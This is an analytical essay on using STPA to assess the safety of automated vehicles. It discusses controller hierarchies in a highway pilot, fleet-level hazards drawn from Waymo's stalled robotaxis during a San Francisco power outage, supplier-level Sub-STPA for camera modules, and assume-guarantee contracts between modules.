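A passenger can ask for a destination, but Yang and colleagues give the final decision to the strategic controller, which must not accept a trip unless it can guarantee that the car will complete it safely. The controller keeps checking this during the trip. If it can no longer guarantee safe completion, it can suggest that the driver take over, or break off the trip and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the state that a minimal risk manoeuvre aims for.

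The tactical controller releases a trajectory for each manoeuvre, and Yang and colleagues consider it the most critical controller in a highway pilot. The operational controller keeps the car as close as possible to that trajectory but doesn't check whether the trajectory is safe.

The paper lists ten sample unsafe control actions, and all of them name the whole highway pilot as the controller. The command is always a "longitudinal or lateral control action", meaning speed or steering. In one, the highway pilot doesn't provide this action while avoiding objects on the highway. This could mean that the tactical controller chose no evasive manoeuvre or that the operational controller didn't carry one out. The control structure was supposed to distinguish these two cases.

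The responsibilities that Yang and colleagues describe do allow a clearer division. For the highway vehicle, it might look like this:

| Controller | Question it has to settle | Unsafe control action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic | Can the car complete this trip safely? | The strategic controller provides the command to continue the trip when dense fog covers the road ahead |
| Tactical | Which manoeuvre is safe now? | The tactical controller provides a lane-change trajectory when a car is approaching fast in the next lane |
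| Operational | Is the car on its trajectory? | The operational controller stops providing the steering command too soon when the car is between two lanes |

The controllers are at different levels of the control hierarchy, so a team that divides control this way still has to choose an abstraction level. Yang and colleagues also show the perception, localisation and driver interface blocks, and they show the inside of the tactical controller in a second diagram.

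### Traffic as part of the controlled process

Yang and colleagues include the road and its traffic in the controlled process, together with the car, because the car's actions change what other people do. The car can also influence people directly with its lights, horn and turn signals, and wireless links to other vehicles and pedestrians will add to this influence. Other researchers treat the road and its traffic as an input to the controllers.

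When the highway vehicle signals a lane change, for example, a driver in the next lane may make room or may speed up to close the gap. The planner then has to react to a situation its own signal helped create. Analysts can trace this loop if they model the other driver as part of the controlled process, but may overlook it if they treat traffic only as an input.

Many SOTIF analyses start from a list of traffic scenarios, which can always omit something. Yang and colleagues propose deriving the scenarios from the interactions between the car and its surroundings instead, and argue that this makes completeness possible in theory. But the derived scenarios can only be as complete as the model of the surroundings, and the paper leaves that model for a later publication. If the model doesn't include corridors for emergency vehicles, analysts won't derive a scenario in which the car blocks one.

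### Fewer loss scenarios

The main benefit Yang and colleagues claim is a smaller set of loss scenarios. Because the operational controller only has to follow a trajectory, analysts who study it can ignore the reasons a trajectory might be dangerous. Yang and colleagues hope this will make it feasible to verify the system without driving billions of test miles.

Dividing control by kind of driving decision can reduce the number of cases a team has to consider. Suppose, for illustration, that the team lists 10 trip conditions, 20 traffic situations and 10 states of the car and road surface. If one controller makes all the decisions, there are 2,000 combinations to consider (10 × 20 × 10), but if each controller depends on only one of the three lists, there are 40 cases (10 + 20 + 10). This reduction is justified only to the extent that the lists are independent, because the team no longer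 examines combinations across them, such as a lane change on ice.

Yang and colleagues applied their control structure to a vehicle that a large manufacturer was designing, and report 13 system-level hazards and 24 control flows. They call these results preliminary. They say the control flows cover "only the strategic and operational controllers", but the paper focuses on the tactical controller and excludes strategic hazards. "Strategic" may be a mistake for "tactical", since the conclusion pairs the tactical controller with the operational one.

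The larger problem is that the paper stops after step three of STPA, so it contains no loss scenarios to count. It also does not compare the control structure with any other. The claim of fewer scenarios is therefore plausible but untested.

### A safe trajectory that becomes unsafe

The division works best if each decision clearly belongs to one controller, but SAE's categories overlap. In the list that Yang and colleagues take from SAE, responding to objects and events is both a tactical and an operational task. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), which uses the same SAE document, lists it only as a tactical function. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) describes a car that constantly assesses risks and plans at both the tactical and operational levels to reduce them.

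Suppose the highway vehicle is overtaking a lorry at 110 km/h. The planner, here the tactical controller, has provided a trajectory that would be safe on a dry road for returning to the right-hand lane. Halfway along it, the tyres hit standing water. The motion controller steers harder, but the car slides wide towards the barrier.

The planner's trajectory was safe given its process model, and the motion controller is keeping the car as close to that trajectory as the grip allows. If the analysts ask only the question assigned to each controller, they may find nothing wrong with either.

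Analysts can still find the problem by examining the feedback between the motion controller and the planner, which the layered drawing shows as a specific connection. The planner needs to know that the car has left its path and how much grip remains to provide a gentler trajectory. The unsafe control action is that the planner provides a new trajectory too late when the car can't follow the old one. This leads to a requirement for each controller: the motion controller must report a deviation above a set limit within a set time, and the planner must respond with a trajectory that suits the lower grip.

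A car that cuts in is harder to handle. If the perception software and planner need half a second to detect it and replace the trajectory, the vehicle, at highway speed, travels about 15 metres on the old one. The carmaker could shorten the delay by letting the motion controller brake for obstacles on its own. But the motion controller would then be judging whether the trajectory is safe, which Yang and colleagues reserve for the controller above it, and the two could disagree. The team would have to analyse that conflict, so the division would save less analysis work than promised.

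### Convoys and quarries

The same reasoning applies to groups of vehicles. When vehicles work together, a person or system may decide which of them goes first, where each one goes, and when they all stop. No controller inside a single car makes these decisions.

An early study of cooperative driving almost reaches this level of abstraction. In *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016) analysed a control module that the Swedish university KTH was building for a competition in which vehicles had to communicate by radio to merge two convoys, cross a T-junction and make way for an ambulance. In the module, a supervisory controller picks a control agent for the situation, and the agent sends target values to the car's low-level controls, much as a tactical controller directs an operational one.

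The team identified seven hazards, nine control loops and 98 unsafe control actions. In one of these actions, the supervisory controller activates cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. But all nine loops are inside one vehicle, and all seven hazards concern that vehicle's distances or acceleration. The analysis can show how the car gets too close to another, but it has no controller for the convoy, so the team couldn't examine decisions such as which convoy moves first.

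Some hazards come from a mismatch between vehicles. *Hazard analysis of concept heavy-truck platooning systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021) used methods other than STPA to study trucks that drive close together under automated control. NHTSA's summary of the study lists a few hazards that the analysts could not reduce to the lowest ASIL, including a difference in tyre grip between the leading and following trucks and a motorcycle cutting in between them.

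Suppose both trucks brake at the same moment from 80 km/h. The leader decelerates at 6 m/s² and stops after about 41 metres. The follower has worn tyres, decelerates at 5 m/s², and needs about 49 metres. If they started 6 metres apart, they collide, although either truck's braking might have been acceptable on its own.

A quarry is easier to model than a public road because one organisation directs the machines. *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS*, by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, applies STPA to a Volvo Construction Equipment site where driverless haulers carry rock between crushers. A fleet control system sends the haulers on their missions, and a site operator monitors production. The paper treats the quarry as a system of systems, meaning a group of machines that work together but have independent ownership, management and life cycles.

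They first included everything in the engineers' blueprints, but the control structure became too complicated, the workload was unmanageable, and it was easy to get absorbed in the internal details of one machine. They then allowed only one box per machine, described how people and machines use the site, and analysed only the signals involved in those uses. This also added signals that no blueprint shows, such as a manager's hand wave. Finally, they checked what happens when two signals change at once, and saw signs of trouble when two actors try to change the state of the same machine.

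One hazard they describe is that a machine stops reporting its position while in repair mode, although other machines rely on that position. Stopping the reports might be sensible for the machine under repair, so an analysis of that machine alone would not reveal the danger. The SUCCESS project's *SUCCESS Final Technical Report* (2020), on the same quarry, adds that haulers arriving at a loading point from different paths can collide even with collision avoidance, because they may not have enough distance to stop. Only one machine must therefore be allowed into the loading point at a time.

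In *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* (2018), Baumgart and colleagues concluded that STPA has certain inadequacies for systems-of-systems and that engineers need better techniques. Their simplified method makes the analysis manageable, but they don't report how many hazards it found or missed compared with the detailed drawing.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo robotaxis stood still in intersections and traffic lanes. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these confirmation requests created a backlog.

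In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, not all of them at dark lights. In more than 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

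Besides causing traffic jams, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

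A rough calculation shows how cautious cars can cause such a backlog if they send even slightly more requests than operators can answer for long enough. Suppose all 70 operators are available and each request takes 30 seconds, so they answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 150 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will stand still for more than two minutes. The actual rates are not public.

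Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators might have to free certain cars first. This is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

The outage prompted a talk at the MIT STAMP Workshop in March 2026. Pimentel and Guska's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) dates the outage to 22 December, but Waymo's filing and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) both confirm that it happened on the 20th. Pimentel and Guska also mention a disruption of wireless communications, while Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

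Pimentel and Guska present two control structures. In the first, a fleet operator directs a remote operator, who supervises one car. The second has many cars and many remote operators, connected by a wireless network. The losses include crashes, congestion at intersections, and blocked emergency crews.

Pimentel and Guska draw the boundary of control differently from the highway pilot paper, which Pimentel also co-wrote. They treat traffic lights, pedestrians and other companies' vehicles as things the fleet can monitor but not control. This is reasonable for a fleet operator, who can reroute the company's own cars but can't direct anyone else's.

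The talk has a gap similar to the one in the highway pilot paper. Its unsafe commands are "timid driving behavior" by one car and wrong advice from a remote operator, and both would fit the control structure with a single car. The first isn't a command in the *STPA Handbook*'s sense because it has no stated context. The talk includes overload of the remote operators among its loss scenarios but lists no unsafe command by the fleet operator. An obvious candidate is suspending the service too late when requests exceed what the remote operators can answer.

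Pimentel and Guska also imagine cars that negotiate with each other at an intersection. These cars are equals, so a diagram in which every command points down doesn't describe them well. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) offers a framework for finding causes of accidents in this kind of collaboration. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) analyzes drone swarms with a version of STPA extended for coordination.

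### Which hazards need a fleet

A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance is not in itself a fleet hazard. KQED notes that one Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin the day before the San Francisco hearing. An analysis of one car could also have uncovered part of the December problem. Kölln's control structure for an SAE Level 5 vehicle includes a remote operator, and analysts could ask in step four why the operator might answer late. They could then require the car to clear the intersection if no reply comes within a set time. Smith argues that a system that simply pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, might be better classified as SAE Level 3 than SAE Level 4.

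The operator shortage itself has to be analyzed at the level of the fleet, because one car can't use up 70 operators or detect whether a late reply is an exception or the start of a citywide jam. Haulers converging on a loading point and trucks with unequal grip also need analysis at the group level. In all three cases, the danger depends on a quantity measured across the group, such as the total number of requests or the difference between two braking distances.

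The fleet model also includes commands that a model of one car would leave out. San Francisco's mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact remote assistance (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

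These measures deal with dark traffic lights, but other events have stopped groups of Waymo's cars since. Dozens got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November after several cars caused jams on flooded streets. Analysts who define the hazard as too many of the fleet's vehicles standing where they block traffic have a reason to look for all three triggers, while those who define it as a car waiting at a dark light will probably look only for power cuts.

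## The case for analysing each supplier's subsystem separately

Carmakers buy many modules from other companies, which often keep their designs secret, so analysts can't always draw what is inside them. Nouri and colleagues, two of whom worked at Volvo Cars, argue that this prevents suppliers from using ordinary STPA, which requires a control structure they can't draw. They propose that the carmaker analyse the car and each supplier analyse only the subsystem it sells, using an adapted method called Sub-STPA.

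Suppliers have good reasons to want a form of STPA they can use. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, refers to STPA, and the failure-based methods that SAE suggests for subsystems can miss problems like slow exposure control.

### Five obstacles

Nouri and colleagues describe five challenges for companies that want to use STPA when several of them develop a car together:

- STPA and the car industry's standards use different terms, so engineers disagree about where the results of each step belong.
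- A single detailed model exposes every company's design and needs experts from every field.
- A supplier can't identify hazards, because it lacks the item definition and the full list of driving scenarios.
- A supplier can't draw the whole control structure, because it knows only its own subsystem.
- No systematic link connects the carmaker's STPA with a supplier's.

The mismatch of terms affects carmakers as much as suppliers. In *The challenges of STPA in European Automotive industry*, Kaiser (2024) also lists ISO 26262 among the hurdles and says it is obligatory for road approval.

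The missing item definition is a particular problem for suppliers. For the highway vehicle, this document would describe what the motorway function does, the speeds and weather it is designed for, and which tasks it leaves to the driver. Without it, the camera supplier may not know whether the car brakes for a stationary lorry by itself or only warns the driver, and so can't judge how dangerous it is to detect the lorry late.

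Suppliers can already work without an item definition, though, because ISO 26262 allows them to develop a "safety element out of context". Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that a supplier can start before the item is fully designed by making assumptions about the car, which the carmaker later checks. A supplier could do the same in STPA by assuming a few vehicle-level hazards, so the third obstacle is less absolute than Nouri and colleagues suggest.

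Working from assumptions also causes problems. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes difficulties in applying the concept when a carmaker, its direct supplier and a chip maker are all involved. Deshpande and Oates (2023), in *Hierarchical Approaches to Product Cyber Security*, point out a similar problem in security, where a component's exposure to risk depends heavily on how the customer uses it.

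Wrong assumptions are also the main danger when a supplier tries to model the rest of the car. Nouri and colleagues give the example of sensor fusion, which selects which sensor to rely on. That selection depends on the surroundings and on what the objects are made of, and a camera company may know little about either. If the company assumes that the radar will always detect a lorry, it may conclude that a late detection by the camera does no harm.

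STPA can handle more than two abstraction levels, contrary to what Nouri and colleagues write. The handbook's aircraft brake example has at least four, although one team had access to everything in that example. A carmaker and its supplier have difficulty because neither can see the other's half of the analysis.

### What the experts confirmed

Nouri and colleagues interviewed 14 safety experts from Swedish industry for one to two hours each between January and March 2023. On average, the experts had 12 years of experience in safety and 15 in the car industry. Most of the questions about current practice were yes/no or multiple choice, and the experts could explain their answers.

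| Statement | Experts who agreed, out of 14 |
| --- | --- |
| Carmakers and suppliers do not have full technical transparency | 12 |
| Subsystem suppliers do not receive the item or function definition | 12 |
| A supplier has access only to requirements and information about its own subsystem | 11 |
| A supplier's analysis should include only its own subsystem | 11 |
| Suppliers usually lack the full list of scenarios | 8 |
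| Sub-STPA is the better choice for a second-tier supplier | 11 |

A second-tier supplier sells to one of the carmaker's direct suppliers, so it is even further from the car's overall design.

The interviews are good evidence that companies withhold information from each other, because these experts deal with the consequences at work. The sample is small and comes from one country, but Nouri and colleagues reasonably point out that supply chains and safety standards are international. The finding on scenarios is weaker, since only 8 of the 14 experts reported the problem.

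The experts' statement about what a supplier's analysis should include is a professional opinion, and they may have based it on what suppliers can do today. A supplier with more information might do a better analysis by including more of the car.

### Sub-STPA on the camera module

Nouri and colleagues illustrate Sub-STPA with a hypothetical camera system that detects objects, much like the highway vehicle's. The example below applies their steps to the lorry beyond the tunnel, using invented numbers.

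The carmaker begins at the vehicle level with ordinary STPA. It draws the ADS as a black box and identifies losses, hazards and unsafe control actions, such as not braking for a stationary vehicle. From these it derives requirements for the ADS. It then works out what the camera module, fusion module, planner and motion controller inside the ADS must each do to meet them.

One question for the camera module is how quickly it must report the lorry. Suppose the lorry comes into view 120 metres ahead while the car is travelling at 110 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 78 metres to stop. The remaining 42 metres give it about 1.4 seconds to detect the lorry and start braking. If the other modules and the brakes take 0.7 seconds and the carmaker keeps 0.2 seconds in reserve, the camera module has 0.5 seconds to report the lorry.

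The carmaker sends the supplier three requirements:

- R1: The module must list a stationary vehicle within 0.5 seconds of its coming into view.
- R2: The module must keep the vehicle on the list as long as it is in view.
- R3: The module must not list a vehicle where there is none.

In step one of Sub-STPA, these requirements replace the losses and hazards. The carmaker has already analysed how the car could hurt someone, so the supplier only has to ask how its module could violate R1, R2 or R3.

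In step two, the supplier draws its own subsystem and puts everything else into one box, the controlled process. In the example by Nouri and colleagues, this box sends light to the camera and receives information about objects in return. For the highway vehicle, it would contain the road, the lorry, the fusion module, the planner and the brakes, and the supplier doesn't need to know how they are connected.

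This stretches the meaning of "controlled process", since a camera doesn't control a lorry. But it has a practical advantage. In the carmaker's system-level drawing, the object list is feedback, so step three doesn't cover it. In the supplier's drawing, the object list is in the place of a command, so the supplier checks it in step three for all four types of error:

| Unsafe output of the camera module | Requirement it breaks | Possible error by the ADS |
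| --- | --- | --- |
| The module does not list a lorry that is lying on its side | R1 | Does not brake |
| The module lists a vehicle when the sun reflects off an empty, wet road | R3 | Brakes when the lane is clear |
| The module lists the lorry too late when the car leaves a dark tunnel | R1 | Brakes too late |
| The module drops the lorry too soon when the camera's view shifts suddenly | R2 | Stops braking too soon |

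The supplier can fill in the first two columns by itself, but only the carmaker can complete the third, because it depends on the radar and the planner.

In step four, the supplier looks for causes. The exposure controller could cause the late detection at the tunnel exit. If the neural network and the tracker need 0.3 seconds to recognise the lorry in clear images, the exposure has to settle within 0.2 seconds. The supplier makes this a requirement for the exposure controller and can trace it to R1. The carmaker can trace R1 to the missing or late brake command, and from there to the hazard.

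If the supplier bought the image sensor from another company, it could pass requirements on to that company in the same way. Nouri and colleagues set no limit on the number of levels.

### Tracing a change between companies

The links matter most when something changes. If the carmaker raises the top speed of the motorway function to 120 km/h, the car needs about 93 metres to stop, which leaves only 0.8 seconds before it has to start braking. The other modules, the brakes and the reserve already take up 0.9 seconds, so no camera could be fast enough. An engineer who follows the links from the braking requirement to R1 will discover this before the update reaches customers. Without the links, the supplier could keep delivering a camera module that meets its contract even though the car could no longer stop in time.

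Changes can also start with the supplier. If a retrained neural network takes 0.1 seconds longer to run, the supplier has to speed up another part of the module or ask the carmaker to allow the extra time. If the module still meets R1, R2 and R3, the carmaker shouldn't have to repeat its own analysis.

Separate analysis is a large part of Sub-STPA's appeal to carmakers that update their software often. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, Nouri's (2026) doctoral thesis on speeding up safety work for such updates, presents the method as a way for each team to analyse its own module and still track changes across the whole product.

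Engineers find it hard to maintain such links even within one company. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes tracing requirements from STPA to the software as challenging and notes that the links are often missing. An STPA of a system as complex as an autonomous vehicle and its surroundings can also produce up to a few thousand requirements, according to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), and engineers have few frameworks for managing them. Nouri and colleagues demonstrate their links on one hypothetical function, which is too small a test to show whether two companies could maintain thousands of links for years.

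### Requirements that are hard to write

Sub-STPA relies on the carmaker to write requirements that a supplier can work from. This is easier for a brake system than for perception software. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), an interview study, reports that the requirements in contracts are often very abstract and give developers little guidance when a system learns from data. One interviewee said that a carmaker can't simply write down what it wants and then get it.

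R1 shows the difficulty, because "a stationary vehicle" could be a lorry, a caravan on its side or a car under a tarpaulin. No camera recognises all of them every time, so the carmaker would also have to specify how often the module may fail and under what conditions. Whether the module stays within that limit depends largely on the images the supplier used to train it. *Automotive Perception Software Development* says that a safety case for perception software has to be traceable to the training data and its labels. The supplier's links would therefore have to extend beyond the exposure controller and the network to the data.

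Some requirements also need expertise from both sides. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) describes how teams in a German research project chose what an automated vehicle should monitor about its own performance. In their example, safety engineers want to know how likely the car is to miss a pedestrian at a crossing. Nobody can measure this directly while the car is driving, so the experts on the detection software suggest substitutes, such as the weather, the car's speed and estimates of the software's uncertainty.

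Their process works both top-down and bottom-up. Safety engineers derive what they need from the safety requirements, while the experts on each function contribute what they know about its limits and failures. In Sub-STPA, the supplier starts only with what the carmaker provides, so if the carmaker forgets a requirement, the supplier's list is incomplete from the start.

Suppose the camera module lists the lorry on time but places it in the next lane. This breaks none of the three requirements, because the carmaker forgot to specify how accurate the position has to be. If suppliers find an output that looks dangerous but breaks no requirement, they should ask the carmaker whether one is missing, just as the carmaker checks its list of hazards when an unsafe control action leads to none of them.

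Schubert and colleagues also found communication difficult in their project, even though the partners were cooperating on shared prototypes. It was often unclear what information each group needed. Some of the trouble between carmakers and suppliers might therefore continue even if they kept nothing secret from each other.

### Other ways to protect a design

Companies can share some information without disclosing everything. In cybersecurity, VDA recommends that suppliers hand over a short version of documents such as the cybersecurity plan and let the customer see the full version on site. The short version of the cybersecurity case summarises the evidence that the supplier has taken suitable measures and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

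A similar arrangement could work for STPA. The camera supplier could send the carmaker its list of unsafe outputs and the requirements they break, but keep its analysis of the causes at its own offices. The carmaker's engineers could visit to check how the supplier dealt with late detection at tunnel exits, without taking away a drawing of the exposure control. This would also prevent the links from revealing how a module works, as they can when they include detailed causes.

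*Automotive Perception Software Development* reports from its interviews that carmakers are willing to pay extra for joint teams with suppliers, because developing a complex system requires regular feedback. A supplier's engineer on such a team could help the carmaker analyse the whole car, at least for the parts that concern the camera, and Sub-STPA would then be less necessary.

Full openness is rare, but the software company Codethink publishes its STPA analysis online with its full history. *Open source safety requirements analysis for autonomous vehicles based on STPA* describes how the company worked with John Thomas of MIT to analyse a software platform for autonomous vehicles. Publishing everything suits a company building open-source software, but a camera maker that competes on its detection algorithm is unlikely to do the same.

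### How strong the evidence is

The support for Sub-STPA itself comes mainly from the 11 of 14 experts who preferred it. Nouri and colleagues presented the two methods without saying which was the original, and used recorded explanations so that every expert heard the same thing. If the experts had chosen at random, 11 or more would have picked Sub-STPA only about 3% of the time, so the preference is probably real.

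The interview setup may still have encouraged the experts to prefer Sub-STPA. Before comparing the methods, they answered questions about what suppliers don't know and confirmed that suppliers can't see the rest of the car. They would then have found it odd to recommend a method that requires suppliers to draw it. The inventors of Sub-STPA also wrote the example for both methods, and the experts judged the results without carrying out either analysis.

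The interviews therefore show that experienced engineers consider Sub-STPA practical for suppliers, but not whether it identifies a camera's dangerous outputs, because nobody counted the hazards or unsafe control actions that each method found or missed.

The evidence for the claimed saving is even weaker. Nouri and colleagues count eight elements in the full control structure for the camera system and two in the Sub-STPA version, and conclude that analysing the whole system takes about four times the effort and cost. They didn't measure working time. If effort grew with the number of possible connections between elements, the whole system would take 28 times the effort. If most of the time went into studying the inside of the camera, there might be hardly any saving.

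The estimate also covers only the supplier's share of the work. Under this proposal, the carmaker still has to analyse the fusion module, the planner and the brakes. The two companies also have to write the requirements, agree on them and maintain the links. Sub-STPA might still save time overall, since a camera supplier no longer has to study a planner it doesn't understand, but counting boxes can't show how much.

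A proper test would be fairly simple to design. Two groups of engineers with similar experience could analyse the same camera module, one with the whole control structure and the other with only the requirements. The organisers could include some known weaknesses in the module, then record how many each group found and how many hours it took.

### Work since 2023

In 2023, Nouri and colleagues named a detailed case study as a next step. Nouri's August 2026 thesis still lists industrial case studies of Sub-STPA as future work. In it, Nouri acknowledges that the support for the method consists of expert opinions, and that these are hard to replicate because they depend on each expert's company and experience.

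Companies may have tried the method without publishing the results. For the thesis, Nouri also reviewed the voluntary safety reports that developers of automated driving systems had published through NHTSA. Most of the reports concentrated on testing, and only one covered safety analysis.

The thesis builds on the same four STPA guides as the 2023 paper. All four guides are older than J3307. According to Vernacchia, practitioners from more than 47 companies wrote J3307.

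Nouri's more recent work uses large language models to draft the HARA. Nine experts from three companies reviewed the output of an early version, and engineers at a carmaker then tried an improved one. They found it useful but insisted that people must check the results. This could speed up the carmaker's work on the whole function, but a camera supplier would still lack the item definition.

*Collaborative Cybersecurity in a Shifting Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) describes how cars' growing dependence on software is breaking down the usual hierarchy of carmaker, first-tier supplier and second-tier supplier. If several companies develop software together, they can't simply pass requirements down a chain.

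A bigger challenge comes from end-to-end driving software, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking requests. Nouri notes that engineers can't explicitly trace how an error spreads between the parts of such a network the way they can between separate modules. If the highway vehicle used one, it would have no separate object list for R1, R2 and R3 to apply to. The supplier could still analyse the image sensor and exposure controller, with requirements for the images they deliver. But the carmaker could no longer assign lorry detection to a camera company and ask that company to analyse it separately.

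## Whether separate analyses miss hazards between modules

When each supplier analyses only its own module, as in Sub-STPA, a hazard between two modules may appear in neither analysis. Leveson and Thomas consider this a basic weakness of decomposition. Rejzek and colleagues warn that a single team can also lose sight of the whole system if it works on separate diagrams. Engineers who favour modular design reply that separate analyses are sound if someone writes down what each module needs from its neighbours and checks that they provide it.

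### A signal that changes its meaning

In an appendix to the handbook, Leveson and Thomas illustrate the problem with a case from Bartley and Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Modern aircraft combine electronic functions that different manufacturers build and update separately. An interface control document lists the signals between these functions, with details such as format and timing, but not the logic that produces them. Engineers assume that a change to one function can't affect the others as long as this document stays the same.

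One of the signals is "flaps extended", which is either true or false. It could mean that the flaps on both wings have reached their first extended position, that they have only left the "up" position, or that the cockpit lever has been moved. The difference matters because the flaps leave the "up" position almost at once but may need 5 to 10 seconds to reach the first extended position, and if the hydraulics fail, the lever moves without the flaps.

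Suppose the flap engineers solve a late design problem by calculating the flap-position signal from the lever position. The interface document is still correct and the flap system still works, but another function that uses the signal may now register the flaps as extended while they are still up. Bartley and Lingberg conclude that the engineers responsible for the receiving function have to assess such a change, because the flap engineers don't know how other functions use the signal.

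The highway vehicle's object list could cause similar trouble. If the camera supplier starts measuring distances from the camera instead of the front bumper, the format stays the same, but every gap appears about two metres longer than it is.

Testing each part thoroughly doesn't necessarily reveal hazards between parts. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner that landed on a very wet runway. Its software allowed the pilots to use reverse thrust only when signals such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed showed that the aircraft had landed. The wheels slid on the water, the pilots couldn't activate reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Thomas (2018) lists separate hardware and software checks for such a system, including one that confirms reverse thrust stays off until several sensors agree. The software can pass this test and still leave the pilots without reverse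 thrust on a wet runway.

These cases show that parts that are sound individually can be dangerous together, but not that every separate analysis would miss the danger. For example, if the interface document had defined "flaps extended" exactly, switching to the lever position would have required changing the document, and the other engineers could have objected.

### Writing down what each module needs

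Engineers call this kind of written agreement a contract. It consists of an assumption, A, about a module's surroundings and a guarantee, G, about what the module does. In *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024), a module implements a contract if its behaviour satisfies G whenever its surroundings satisfy A.

For the highway vehicle's camera module, the assumption might be that the lens is clean and the car's nose dips by no more than two degrees. The guarantee might be that the module lists a stationary vehicle within 0.5 seconds after it comes into view. The carmaker's requirements R1 to R3 for the camera supplier were all guarantees. With a contract, the supplier would also tell the carmaker the assumptions those guarantees depend on.

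Let E be the road and weather conditions the car is designed for, and S the requirement that it stops before reaching a stationary vehicle. Separate analyses are then sufficient if:

- for every module, A implies G;
- for every module, E and the other modules' guarantees together imply A;
- E and all the guarantees together imply S.

A supplier can check alone whether its module meets its guarantee. The carmaker has to check whether each module gets what it needs from the modules around it, and whether the guarantees are together enough to make the car safe. For this it needs a diagram of all the modules, though each one can remain a black box.

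*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (2024) includes a separate step to check that a component doesn't need more than its neighbours guarantee. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), the analysis can start at any level, from one automated driving function to a city's emergency services, and engineers handle dependencies between subsystems at the level of the system that contains them. So the defenders of separate analysis also want someone to look at the whole system, and they differ from Leveson and Thomas mainly in how much that person needs to examine.

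### How contracts can fail

The most obvious weakness is an assumption that nobody writes down. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on the region's ferries move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferries stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. A contract could have prevented this only if the device's designers had written down their assumption that a car with its engine off moves only when someone is stealing it, and people rarely write down assumptions that seem so obvious to them.

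Contracts can also make a module look better than it is. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with machine-learning components, a test run satisfies a contract if A implies G, so it also satisfies the contract whenever A is false. Suppose the camera's lens is dirty in 900 of 1,000 test drives, and the module lists the lorry too late in 10 of the other 100. The module satisfies its contract in 99% of all drives, although it was late in 10% of the drives with a clean lens. The carmaker therefore also has to know how often the assumption is true.

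Feedback loops cause a less obvious problem, as in the lane change where the highway vehicle's camera loses sight of a motorcycle. The camera module is guaranteed to keep tracking the motorcycle, assuming the car doesn't turn sharply. The planner is guaranteed not to turn the car sharply towards another vehicle, assuming the camera keeps tracking it. If the car turns sharply and the camera loses the motorcycle, both assumptions are false, so neither module has broken its contract. The contracts still appear to fit together, because each module's assumption matches the other's guarantee.

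Engineers can avoid this by adding time to the contracts, so that each module must keep its guarantee at any moment if the others have kept theirs up to that moment. If a guarantee fails, some module must have been the first to break its own, and that module's analysis can reveal the failure. This works only if the engineers notice that the guarantees depend on each other in a loop.

### Three modules on time and a car too late

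The following invented example continues the one for Sub-STPA, in which a lorry comes into view 120 metres ahead of the highway vehicle. The vehicle is travelling at 110 km/h and has to start braking within about 1.4 seconds.

The carmaker allows the camera module 0.5 seconds, the fusion module 0.2, the planner 0.2, and the motion controller and brakes 0.3. The total is 1.2 seconds, and the car should stop more than 5 metres before the lorry. In tests, every module stays within its limit.

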